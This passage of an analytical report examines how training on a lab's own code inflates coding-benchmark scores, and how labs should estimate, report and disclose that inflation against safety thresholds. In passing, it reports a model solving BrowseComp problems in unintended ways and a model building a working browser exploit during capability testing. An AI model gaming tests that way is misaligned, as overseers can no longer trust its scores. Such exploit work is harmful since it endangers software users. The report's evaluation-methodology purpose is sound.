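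Assuming the same of a current coding model would be risky. GPT-2 went through its pretraining data 20 times, which should strengthen its memory of the answers, but its fine-tuning was also very large relative to its size. The timing of exposure probably matters in both cases. Memory of a snapshot seen early in pretraining has a long time to fade, while little training follows a pull request used as a practice task in the last round of reinforcement learning.

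### Why a stronger model can gain less

Larger models tend to memorise more, which suggests that inflation should grow with scale. But they also solve more tasks without help, and recalling a solution adds nothing to the score if the model would have solved the task anyway. If the chance of recall doesn't depend on a task's difficulty,

gain = r × (1 − s)

where r is the chance that the model recalls a usable solution to an exposed task, and s is its solve rate without exposure. The following rates are invented:

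| | Recall (r) | Solve rate without exposure (s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10% | 20% | 8 points |
| Stronger model | 30% | 80% | 6 points |

The stronger model recalls three times as many solutions but gains less from them. The effect of exposure can therefore fall, as BenchChecker found it did between 2024 and 2025, even if models memorise more than before. A lab also can't apply an inflation estimate from an easy test to a hard one. On tasks the stronger model solves only 20% of the time by itself, the same recall rate would give a gain of 24 points.

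The published results conflict less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues studied text overlap in weak models, which had a lot of room to improve. Wu and colleagues studied solve rates, using a filter that left a harder mix of tasks. Anthropic's main result concerns the difference between two strong models. None of these studies establishes how much exposure raises a current model's solve rate on a company's own pull requests.

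### Comparing with an earlier model

A lab can estimate the difficulty gap with an older model that trained on none of the solutions. If the older model also does better on the tasks that were exposed for the new model, those tasks are probably easier. Suppose there are 100 tasks in each group:

| | Exposed for the new model | Clean for both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
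| Older model | 40% | 35% | 5 points |

The older model's 5 points can't come from exposure, so the lab subtracts them:

gain = (60 − 45) − (40 − 35) = 10 points

Half of the 200 tasks were exposed, so the estimated inflation is 0.5 × 10, or 5 points. Without that inflation, the new model's overall score would be 47.5% instead of 52.5%.

This method cancels out many problems. If the new model handles tools better than the older one, it should gain on both groups. Faulty tests also cancel out, provided they are equally common in the two groups.

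#### The margin of error

The estimate combines four solve rates, each with its own sampling error. If the four samples are independent, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100 + 0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.35 × 0.65/100)

or about 19 points. The true gain could be anything from a small loss to 29 points, so 100 tasks per group are far too few. With 1,000 tasks per group the margin is about 6 points.

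The real margin is usually narrower because both models attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones. Suppose the older model solves only five tasks in each group of 100 that the new one doesn't. The margin is then about 13 points, or about 4 points with 1,000 tasks per group and the same proportions. A lab should calculate the margin from its existing task-by-task results. Running each task several times reduces the effect of random variation between attempts, but is not a substitute for more tasks.

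#### The assumption about difficulty

The method assumes that, without exposure, the difficulty gap in percentage points would be the same for both models. This is plausible if their skills are similar but doubtful if one is much weaker. Suppose the older model had solved 10% of the first group and 5% of the second. The difference is still 5 points, so the estimated gain is still 10. But the older model solved twice as many tasks in the first group, which suggests a large gap in difficulty. If the first group's odds (solved tasks to failed tasks) are the same multiple of the second group's for both models, the new model should solve about 63% of the first group without exposure, so its actual 60% would be no evidence of a gain.

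A lab should therefore choose the most capable older model it knows was unexposed, and check whether the two ways of calculating the gain agree. They do in the original example, since the odds version gives a gain of 9.7 points.

Authorship can also break the assumption. If the clean tasks are recent and the older model wrote many of their reference changes, it will do unusually well on them. That makes its score difference between the groups too small, or even negative, and the estimated gain too large. Comparing only tasks with human-written references avoids this. Matching the groups by the number of files changed and by whether the description hints at the solution also helps. Wu and colleagues found such hints in 21 of the 61 sampled unflagged tasks that all ten leading systems solved, and in none of the 25 unflagged tasks that all ten failed.

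One check is to run the same comparison on two older models that were both unexposed. The estimate should be close to zero. If it is 8 points, the difficulty gap varies that much between models, and a result of 10 points for the new model is weak evidence that exposure raised its score.

Evaluators can rarely use the method on popular public benchmarks, because nearly every capable model has training data from after most of the fixes. A lab testing on its own code can use it more easily, provided it kept an older model that never trained on the repository.

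### Leaving out components at random

Only the developer of a model can run the most convincing test, which is to decide by chance what the model trains on. The following design is a proposal:

1. Divide the codebase into components, and treat closely connected ones as a single unit.
2. Pair units of similar size, age and difficulty.
3. In each pair, choose one unit at random and exclude it from every training stage, together with everything derived from it.
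4. After training, test the model on past changes from both units and compare the solve rates.

Because the groups are chosen at random, any remaining difference in difficulty between them is due to chance, which the margin of error accounts for. The lab also doesn't need to train a second model, since a single training run contains both groups.

The comparison still combines two effects, because a model that never trained on a component lacks both the solutions and familiarity with its code. The effect of familiarity may be large. When Wu and colleagues extended their analysis to RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark, models gave the exact answer up to 60% more often for repositories in their training data than for others. To separate the effects, a lab could add a third group of components and train only on snapshots of them from before the test changes. The score difference between full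 training and old snapshots would mostly measure the gain from exposure to the solutions, and the difference between old snapshots and no training would measure the gain from familiarity.

The number of components limits the precision more than the number of tasks does, because tasks from one component tend to be alike. If each component supplies m tasks, and the correlation between results within a component is ρ, the margin widens by a factor of

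√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose a lab has 40 components with 50 tasks each and excludes half of the components from training. At solve rates near 50%, the difference in solve rates would have a margin of error of 4.4 points if the tasks were independent, and 8.1 points if tasks within a component had a correlation of 0.05. Adding components would reduce the margin more than adding tasks to the existing ones. The lab can also subtract an older model's solve rate on each component, which removes some of the variation in difficulty.

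#### Why not exclude single changes

Choosing individual pull requests at random would provide many more units, but a shared codebase makes this impractical. If the draw excluded the restart fix, the lab would have to remove `data_position` from every later snapshot. Later changes rely on that value, so the lab would have to either train on broken code or rewrite months of history by hand.

Follow-up changes and copies elsewhere would also reveal the fix to the model, so the excluded tasks would be partly exposed and the measured gain would be too small. If the true gain is 20 points and the solutions to 30% of the excluded tasks still reach the model, the measured gain is only 14 points. Components have this problem too, but less often, because most references to a piece of code come from nearby code.

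A lab can randomise individual changes if it only wants to measure how much bug-fix examples and reinforcement learning tasks add beyond the code itself. An example that pairs a bug report with its patch is a separate record from the repository snapshots, and so is a practice task. The lab can therefore leave the snapshots unchanged and randomly choose which pull requests also become examples or tasks. The difference in solve rates between the chosen pull requests and the rest shows how much the examples and tasks add. Given Yang and colleagues' results for paired data, that may be the larger part of the gain.

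## Reporting the result and deciding what it supports

A model trained on a lab's code can do better on a test because it learned the solutions or because it learned how the codebase works. The hardest judgement in reporting a result is whether to count the benefit of learning the codebase, because it depends on what the lab wants to claim.

### Whether familiarity is part of the skill

The argument for counting familiarity is that everyone who does the job knows the codebase. OpenAI describes OpenAI PRs as a way to track when models can "automate the job of an OpenAI research engineer". A model deployed inside the company would also have information about the codebase, from training or from documentation that its tools load at the start of each session. A test that removes this information measures how the model would perform in an unfamiliar codebase.

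One counterargument is that familiarity with a codebase may not carry over to new code. Knowing the current training program's names and folders helps little once a team replaces that program, and AI research involves many new programs.

Familiarity also makes results from different labs hard to compare. These invented scores show what could happen if two labs each tested both companies' models on their own code:

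| | Lab A's code | Lab B's code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's model | 60% | 48% | 54% |
| Lab B's model | 50% | 58% | 54% |

Each lab could truthfully announce that its own model was 10 points better. The two models' averages across both codebases are the same, but only someone with access to both codebases could calculate them.

A model's familiarity with the codebase should therefore count only when the claim is about work on that codebase, rather than engineering in general. Even then, it should be limited to what an employee could have known at the time. A snapshot from a year after the restart fix contains information about how engineers later reorganised the code, which nobody working on the bug could have known.

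For either kind of claim, a model has an illegitimate advantage if it has already learned the solution in training. Labs test models on old code changes to predict how they will do on new ones, for which nobody has written solutions yet.

Bugs that another team has already fixed are a borderline case. For example, a second team's program may lose its place in the data just as the first team's did. An employee who remembers the first team's fix will reuse it. When the claim is about usefulness inside the lab, a model that reuses the fix is also using experience, because the fix existed before the second team's task arose. The lab can keep such tasks for that claim if they are about as common in the test as in ordinary work, but it should remove them for a claim about general skill.

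### Matching the claim to the test

| Claim | What to test | Does familiarity count? |
|---|---|---|
| The model is good at software engineering in general | Clean tasks from several organisations' code, none of it used in training | No |
| The model is useful to this lab's engineers | The version they use, on clean tasks that resemble their current work | Yes |
| The model is better than its predecessor | Both models with the same tools, on tasks that are clean for both | Only if the claim is about work inside the lab |
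| The model is below a safety threshold for AI research | The most capable version that the lab uses internally | Yes |

A single company's repository is a poor basis for the claim about general skill, even if every task is clean, because it reflects one set of tools and habits. Privately written code avoids both exposure and familiarity. In SRE-Bench, which OpenAI describes as designed to be contamination-free, models must work out how compiled programs function without seeing the source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the benchmark's 262 tasks with four attempts at each. But the tasks come from only 19 programs, so they provide much less evidence than 262 unrelated tasks would.

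Whether a result supports the claim about usefulness depends partly on how much of the job people did before the model started. In OpenAI's pull-request tests, people write a prompt that describes the required changes, so someone has already noticed the problem and decided what to do about it. A high solve rate shows that the model can carry out a described change, which is only part of a research engineer's job. OpenAI's newer test on 41 research bugs covers more of the job because the model also has to find the cause of each bug.

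Claims about progress need a stable test. OpenAI has replaced its tests on internal code twice since December 2025, and a reader can follow progress across such a change only if some models have scores on both the old test and the new one.

### Errors at a safety threshold

OpenAI's standard for High capability in AI self-improvement, the level of a mid-career research engineer, doesn't translate directly into a solve rate. The engineers who wrote the reference changes solved every task, but they knew the code and could take as long as they needed. An equally experienced engineer from another team might fail many of the same tasks if given only a day.

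A lab can set a threshold by having people take the test. OpenAI had 12 independent experts with PhDs answer one set of biology questions and used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. OpenAI's description of Monorepo-Bench doesn't include a human score. A lab that collects one should choose engineers who know the codebase about as well as the model does, because otherwise familiarity will favour either the engineers or the model.

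#### A score below the threshold

Exposure usually raises a score, so a model that scores below the threshold despite exposure would probably have scored lower without it. If the threshold is 80% and the model scores 70%, contamination strengthens the finding that it hasn't reached the threshold.

This applies only to errors that raise the score, though. Poor tools, unclear prompts and faulty tests lower it. OpenAI notes that its evaluations are a lower bound on what a model might do, because better prompting, longer runs or different software around the model could bring out more. Both kinds of error belong in the estimate:

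capability = score − inflation + shortfall

where the shortfall is the number of points the model lost to such problems. With a score of 70%, inflation of 6 points and a shortfall of 12, the model's capability on the test is 76%, still below the threshold. Without the inflation it would be 82%. A lab that hasn't measured the inflation should assume it is zero when it claims that a model is below a threshold, because contamination may not be there to offset the shortfall.

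The unsolvable problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A made scores too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. OpenAI used this test as part of its evidence when it ruled out High capability for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. The best score by any model was 8.33%. OpenAI's conclusion is probably still right, because even if half the problems had been unsolvable, the best model would have solved only about 17% of the rest. If scores had been near the threshold, the same flaw could have hidden a dangerous capability.

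The result for Astra is harder to judge. OpenAI reports that Astra's score of 78.05% on the 41 research bugs is below the indicative threshold for High. With so few tasks, the 95% margin is about 13 points either way, even if the tasks are independent. Exposure to the solutions would strengthen the finding that Astra is below the threshold, because it would tend to raise the score. The finding is less certain because the sample is small and Astra may have scored below its true ability.

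#### A score above the threshold

When contamination inflates a score that is above the threshold, the lab may raise a false alarm and delay a model that needs no additional safeguards, or someone may cite the contamination to dismiss a result that would have been above the threshold anyway. If the threshold is 80%, the score is 86%, and the estimated inflation is 6 points with a margin of 5, the corrected score is between 75% and 85%. That range includes the threshold, so the lab can't tell whether the model would have exceeded it without contamination.

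One option is to act as though the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI did this when it treated GPT-5.4 Thinking's cyber capabilities as High because it couldn't rule that level out.

The other option is to look for evidence that recall can't explain, as OpenAI did for Astra's cyber capabilities. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench may have been inflated, so OpenAI's experts also asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used, well-protected software. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Astra can't have memorised flaws that nobody had reported, so this is much better evidence than the benchmark score for OpenAI's conclusion that it had reached the Critical level.

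For code changes, the equivalent is to give the model bugs that the lab's engineers haven't fixed yet. No solution exists, so the model can't have trained on one. The lab won't have hidden tests ready for these bugs, so it has to pay engineers to review the results, which limits the number of tasks. But 30 unsolved bugs could settle whether a suspiciously high score reflects real skill.

#### When exclusion makes the score too low

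A lab that excludes its repositories from training gets a cleaner test, but it may underestimate a version trained on them. Google's specialised model scored 1.05 times as high as the ordinary one on internal tasks. At that ratio, a released model scoring 77% would have an internal counterpart at about 81%. If the threshold were 80%, the lab would report a model below it while its engineers used a version above it.

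For this threshold, the lab should therefore test the internal version on reserved components and account for how familiar it would be with those components in daily use. If the lab tests only the released version, it should limit the finding to that version.

### What labs disclose

OpenAI often states how a test relates to its training data, but not for its tests on internal code:

| Test | Report | Statement about overlap with training data |
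|---|---|---|
| Biology questions made with Gryphon Scientific | OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | Uncontaminated, because they were made in-house and never published |
| Prompt injection | OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | Drawn from the same data as the training examples |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex | No overlap with the training set |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safety training) | OpenAI, Astra | Half the prompts came from an attacker model that generated no training data |
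| ExploitBench | OpenAI, Astra | Possibly inflated, so OpenAI added newer flaws |
| OpenAI PRs | OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex | None |
| Monorepo-Bench | OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | None |
| 41 internal research bugs | OpenAI, Astra | None |

Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised its report to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. It could add a similar sentence about the internal bugs without revealing anything about the code.

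Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5's AI research ability with a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, two internal suites of AI research tasks and a survey of staff who use the model. The first internal suite includes training a language model and writing a compiler. These problems were made for testing, so a snapshot of the company's repository wouldn't necessarily contain their solutions. Transcripts of earlier models' attempts would be a more likely source of exposure. The SWE-bench subset has the usual problems of a public benchmark.

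Anthropic also set a good example when it corrected its published score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. A later check showed that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 11 problems in unintended ways, so Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. The model still solved eight, and the score for its multi-agent setup fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as failures would have lowered the score nearly four times as much. A lab can't rerun a task this way if the leak was in training, but it should be just as open about the correction.

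Google tracks machine learning research as one of four risk domains, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google DeepMind's card for a newer model, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, lists a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, with a caveat that knowledge in some domains may stop at January 2025. An evaluator who wants tasks the model hasn't seen in training would need to treat March 2026 as the earliest safe cutoff. Judging how familiar the model is with a codebase would require knowing whether the January 2025 date applies to code.

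*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) assessed 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. To earn the point for overlap, a developer must report the overlap for every capability test and describe its general method. Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI zero on this question for o3. The average overall transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, although the index also changed many of its questions.

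The index's example of a good answer gives an overlap percentage for each of four public benchmarks, calculated by matching short sequences of text. Reporting this would be a large improvement on current practice, but it isn't enough for a test on internal code, because text matching misses some exposure and an overlap percentage doesn't show how the model performed on the clean tasks.

### A model disclosure

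The company in the restart example could publish the following without revealing any code. All the details are invented:

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Model | The internal version that the company's engineers use |
| Tasks | 1,000 pull requests merged from January 2023 to June 2026, 25 from each of 40 components |
| Conditions | One attempt per task, with no internet access or later version history |
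| Newest data in each training stage | Pretraining: 31 January 2026. Selected code and documents: 15 April. Supervised fine-tuning: 30 June. Reinforcement learning, including environment files: 10 August |
| Exclusions | 20 components, chosen at random, and everything traced back to them, at every stage |
| Reference changes | Earlier models wrote 35%, among all tasks and among clean ones |
| Search of training data | Covered 97% of the data; the company had deleted the rest. Found solutions to 20 tasks from excluded components: 12 in agent transcripts, 5 in other repositories and 3 in synthetic data |
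| Canaries | None of 200 reached 10 bits. The method reliably detects four copies but not one |
| Questions about solutions | Flagged 5% of clean tasks, and 4% of newer tasks that cannot have been in the training data |
| Other uses of the tasks | None in choosing checkpoints or data mixtures |

The company counts a task as clean if it comes from an excluded component and the search found no solution to it. This leaves 480 tasks:

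| Tasks | Number | Solve rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 63.0% | ± 4.4 points |
| Clean | 480 | 57.5% | ± 6.5 points |
| Clean, with human-written references | 312 | 45.5% | ± 7.3 points |
| Clean, with model-written references | 168 | 79.8% | ± 7.1 points |

The margins of error assume a correlation of 0.05 between tasks from the same component. After using an older model to correct for difficulty, the company estimates that training on a component raised the solve rate on its tasks by 8 percentage points, with a 95% range of 0 to 16. This gain includes the effects of both having seen solutions and being familiar with the component.

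The clean score of 57.5% is probably a little low as a measure of the model's usefulness inside the company, because engineers would use it on components it is familiar with. If the entire gain came from familiarity, the figure would be about 65.5%. It could therefore be higher than the overall score of 63%, even though that score includes exposed tasks. The overall score also includes components the model was unfamiliar with, which made up half of the total.

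Before testing the model, the company had its own engineers attempt a sample of the tasks that have human-written references, and set the safety threshold at 75%. The model solved 45.5% of the clean tasks with such references. Adding the full margin of 7.3 points and the largest plausible gain of 16 points brings this to just under 69%, assuming the gain is no larger on these tasks than on the others. The company can report that the model is below the threshold if it also has evidence that better prompts and tools would add less than 6 points.
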